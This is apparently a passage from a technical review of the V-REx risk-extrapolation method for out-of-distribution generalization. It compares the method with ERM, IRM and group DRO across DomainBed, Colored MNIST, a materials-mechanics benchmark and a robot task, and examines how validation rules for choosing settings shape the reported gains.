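
The averages of ERM and V-REx over the four datasets differ by less than 0.03 points. On individual datasets, V-REx gains at most 0.5 points over ERM and loses at most 0.8, and both differences are about as large as their uncertainty. Most other methods do no better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with ERM and eight alternatives, and no alternative beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

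These results are from 2020 and 2021. V-REx did no better in 2022, when Eastwood and colleagues tested it on five image datasets and it scored 1.4 points lower than ERM.

### From 68.7% to 52.1%

The Colored MNIST result seems to contradict the original experiments, in which V-REx reached 68.7% and ERM 17.1%. One difference is that the original experiments tested only on the environment with reversed colours, whereas DomainBed averages over all three. If the environments have their original colour error rates, we can work out what ERM should learn in each case:

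| Colour error rate at test | Colour error rates in training | Training average | Rule ERM learns | Test accuracy of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | Colour | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | Shape | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | Shape | 75% |

In the last two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour is nearly useless on average and ERM already relies more on shape. The expected average is 53.3%, close to ERM's 52.0%.

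V-REx's 52.1% therefore conceals an almost complete failure in the reversed environment. If its accuracy in the other two was between 70% and 75%, its accuracy there was between 6% and 16%. Averaging makes this failure look milder, but it doesn't cause it. The main cause is the selection rule, as the results for other methods suggest:

| Selection rule, Colored MNIST | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
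| Training-environment validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-environment-out validation | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Test-environment validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

The first and third rules choose from the same 20 trained networks. IRM scores 18 points higher when the choice depends on test data, so some of those networks largely ignored colour but were not selected by validation on the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not run V-REx, but any method that stops relying on colour loses accuracy on the training environments and so has the same problem.

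The low scores in the second row probably come from cases where the reversed environment is one of the two training environments. Each validation run then trains on one relation between colour and label and tests on nearly the opposite one. A network that learns colour is wrong on 80% or 90% of the images, while one that learns nothing is wrong on half. The rule may therefore favour settings that prevent the network from learning much.

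### Beyond Colored MNIST

Better selection alone would probably not produce large gains on the other DomainBed datasets. Without Colored MNIST, the average accuracy over the remaining six datasets is:

| Selection rule, six datasets | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 69.5 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Test-environment validation | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

Even with access to test data, IRM is 1.8 points behind ERM. About half of that gap comes from DomainNet, the dataset on which IRM did worst relative to ERM. This suggests that these datasets give invariance methods little to exploit, although the result covers only IRM, and a search over 20 combinations of settings may miss good ones.

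Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environments in Colored MNIST change the relation between image and label, while those in the other datasets mainly change what the images look like. In PACS, for instance, a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must recognize sketches. Equal losses on those three styles don't ensure that the network can extract a dog's shape from a line drawing. The styles may also differ in difficulty, which V-REx can't distinguish from an unstable feature.

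Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to large networks, careful tuning and varied image augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Randomly changing the colours of training images discourages a network from using colour, even if colour doesn't vary between the training environments. Augmentation can achieve part of what V-REx aims for, but the developer has to guess which features to alter.

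### Borrowing settings from another dataset

A developer can also choose the settings on a different problem for which test data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this works only if the two problems are closely enough related. An early experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows how much of a gain can remain when settings are transferred this way. The researchers chose each method's settings by its test accuracy on VLCS, then used them unchanged on PACS. They started from AlexNet, an older image network, and averaged the results of ten runs.

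| Method | VLCS, where the settings were chosen (%) | PACS, with the same settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| V-REx | 73.3 | 71.1 |

V-REx's lead over ERM shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.5. About two thirds of the remaining lead comes from the sketches, where V-REx scored 59.6% and ERM scored 58.4%, each with a margin of error of more than half a point.

This small gain is not evidence for extrapolation, because the penalty strength was only $\beta=0.1$. V-REx gives an environment a negative weight only if its loss is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean, which is 15 for three training environments. A network that gives all seven PACS classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of only $\ln 7\approx1.95$, so a gap of 15 would not occur in normal training. If the code averaged the losses instead of adding them, the threshold would be 5, which is still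 far too high. V-REx must therefore have kept all the weights positive and only mildly shifted them towards the harder styles.

Settings borrowed from another problem can also be too weak if the new problem's environments differ less. If the colour error rates in Colored MNIST's training environments were 0.175 and 0.125 instead of 0.20 and 0.10, their average would stay the same but their difference would halve. The thresholds at which the shape rule wins on 0-1 error would then move from $\beta=80$ to 320 and from $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$ to −1.5. A developer can measure how much the losses differ between environments, but the right adjustment also depends on how much accuracy the spurious feature adds, which is usually unknown.

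The settings chosen on the paper's cart-and-pole task (a penalty strength of 1, raised to that level after 10,000 steps) also worked well on its other two control tasks. But the three tasks were unusually similar, since they all came from the same simulator suite and had the same kind of spurious observation.

### Predicting the energy of stretched materials

Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, found much larger gains from V-REx without using test data to choose the settings. They turned handwritten digits into simulated blocks of material in which the digit is stiffer than the background. The network receives a map of the block's stiffness and predicts the elastic energy stored when the block is stretched in two directions.

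The digit is up to 100 times as stiff as the background in one training environment and up to 90 times in the other. The four test environments lower this maximum further, to 75, 50, 25 and 10. At maximums of 50 and above, the digit barely deforms, so its exact stiffness has little effect on the energy. At 25 and 10, the digit begins to stretch, a change that Yuan and colleagues call a "mechanism shift". Strictly, all four tests involve covariate shift, because the simulator would compute the same energy for the same block in every environment.

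They excluded penalty strengths too weak to affect training, then chose among the rest by the error on held-out data from the training environments. Without the exclusion, they could have selected a version of V-REx that was effectively ERM. They introduced the penalty once ERM's validation error stopped falling. The table gives the root mean squared error for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with predictions averaged over 15 training runs.

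| Maximum stiffness ratio at test | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 35.8 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 42.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 10.6 |

V-REx reduces the error by a factor of 2.6 to 5.6. At a ratio of 25, the energies have a standard deviation of 37.9, so ERM does worse than always predicting their average. V-REx also has a lower error than ERM at all four ratios with a simpler fully connected network, and with both networks on a second dataset made from letters.

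The stiffness ratios in these tests are far extrapolations of the training ratios. A ratio of 75 is 2.5 times the second training ratio minus 1.5 times the first, and a ratio of 10 is 9 times the second minus 8 times the first. But the test distributions are not extrapolations of the training distributions, because no weighting of those two distributions can produce blocks with a new stiffness. As in the control tasks, V-REx must have helped by making the network less sensitive to the quantity that varied in training.

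Here the penalty could produce negative weights, even though the chosen strength was only $\beta=1$. With two environments, an environment's weight is negative if its loss is more than $1/\beta$ below the mean. If training used the mean squared error, root mean squared errors of 7.0 and 7.2 would correspond to losses of 49.0 and 51.8. The easier environment's loss would be 1.4 below the mean, giving it a weight of −0.4. A penalty strength that is negligible for cross-entropy can therefore be strong for squared errors with large numerical values.

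It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from equalizing the losses. IRM and a penalty on differences between the environments' gradients also beat ERM in all of these tests, and the gradient penalty was the best method for the convolutional network on the letters. ERM also overfitted. With the simpler network, its error was 2.0 on the training data and 20.9 on held-out data from the same environments. IRM lowered the held-out error to 16.5, so its penalty also acted as ordinary regularization, and V-REx's may have done so too. Comparing V-REx with an ERM network regularized to the same degree would separate the effect of regularization from that of equalizing the losses.

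V-REx has the practical advantage of needing little computation. Yuan and colleagues note that it forms its penalty from the environment losses alone, while the other two methods must also compute gradients of those losses.

### Biased samples of the same materials

Yuan and colleagues also tested a spurious correlation. They selected blocks from one simulation so that, as stored energy rose, total stiffness rose in a training environment of 9,800 blocks and fell in another of 200. Stiffness fell more consistently with rising energy in two test environments, and a third contained randomly selected blocks.

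V-REx lowered the error of the simpler network but not that of the convolutional network. This may be because ERM's error for the convolutional network on the digit data was already between 10.9 and 13.2, which left less room for improvement.

The first is the weighting. Yuan and colleagues' ERM objective adds the losses of the two environments, so both count equally despite their different sizes. After they set aside validation data, the environments had 7,840 and 160 training blocks, so each block in the small environment counts 49 times as much as one in the large environment. ERM on the pooled data would have given the counterexamples in the small environment far less weight.

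The simulator also adds no noise to the energies, so a network that learned the physics exactly would have zero loss in every environment and would gain nothing from knowing the total stiffness separately. A more capable network can stop relying on that shortcut here, but not in Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, and colour helps to predict which ones. This experiment is therefore not a regression version of Colored MNIST, and its result is weak evidence of how V-REx handles a spurious feature that is more accurate than the stable one.

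### Robots, tables and larger models

Recent work on robots and tabular data has examined related shifts but hasn't tested V-REx. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trained a simulated robot to place a red block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations. The table and bowl had three combinations of colours in training and a new one at test that exaggerated the differences in green and blue. Ordinary imitation learning succeeded almost always in training but much less often with the new colours, while Majumdar's method remained reliable. It trains the network's features so that a statistical detector, processing the examples in the order they were collected, can't find any change in those features. The method therefore needs no environment labels, which is useful when conditions such as daylight change continuously.

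This robot task would suit a test of V-REx, but it would also show how restrictive the premise about directions is. In colour values, the new table colour is a weighted sum of the three training colours with weights −5, 1 and 5, while the new bowl colour requires weights of 0, −0.25 and 1.25. No single weighting of the environments gives both, even though the test changes only colours that varied during training. Training for equal losses could still help if it made the network ignore both colours.

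Majumdar also used a version of Colored MNIST with colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 in training, on which his method performed about as well as IRM. In this version, colour's worst training error (0.40) is higher than shape's (0.25), so group DRO would already favour shape. Adding V-REx to the comparison would therefore not have shown whether negative weights matter.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift in tabular data, and the same distinction helps to organize the results for V-REx. In a *diversity shift*, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, but the process that generates the labels stays the same. In a *correlation shift*, a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses. The paper studied only diversity shift. It removed a connected region from the inside of each of 40 regression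 datasets and used that region as the test set. A model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features lost less accuracy on the removed regions than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees.

Dimitriadis and colleagues describe risk extrapolation but don't run it. Each of their datasets supplied a single training environment, so the method would have had no effect unless they had divided the data. Their result suggests that the form of the model can matter more than the weighting of its losses when the inputs are new but the underlying relation is smooth.

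None of the experiments in this section tests V-REx on graph data, the fine-tuning of language models or the training of reward models, which score a language model's answers. The largest networks in the DomainBed experiments are ResNet-50 image models, which are small by current standards. A large pretrained model may already have learned the stable features that V-REx needs, which would make the timing of the penalty less critical. It may also fit its training data so closely that the losses no longer differ between environments. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment that varies only the penalty.

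### Gains by type of shift

V-REx has its largest gains when the test environment exaggerates or reverses a difference that already exists between the training environments:

| Change at test | Dataset | Data used to choose the settings | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation reverses | Colored MNIST, original test | Test environment | 17.1% | 68.7% |
| Correlation reverses in one of three tests | Colored MNIST, DomainBed | Training environments | 52.0% | 52.1% |
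| Training shift continues | Materials, stiffness ratio 50 | Training environments | Error of 35.8 | Error of 7.9 |
| New visual style | PACS | Training environments | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| New visual style | OfficeHome | Training environments | 67.5% | 66.7% |

The medical results roughly fit this pattern, since V-REx improved on ERM when the source of an X-ray became misleading but not when the test data came from an unfamiliar heart-failure study. Among newer tests, Matymov and colleagues' 2025 experiment with bird images best isolates the effect of the variance penalty. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points, though with the help of group labels for the validation data.

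Validation on the training environments was good enough for the materials and useless for Colored MNIST because of how much training accuracy the model loses by ignoring the unstable feature, not because of the type of shift. For stiff digits, knowing the exact stiffness barely helps predict the energy, so a network can become less sensitive to it and still predict well in training. A network that ignores colour in Colored MNIST loses ten points of training accuracy, which lowers its validation score. Training-environment validation can therefore find a useful penalty when the unstable feature adds little accuracy in training. When the feature adds a lot, ERM is most likely to rely on it, and the developer needs evidence from outside the training environments to justify a strong penalty.
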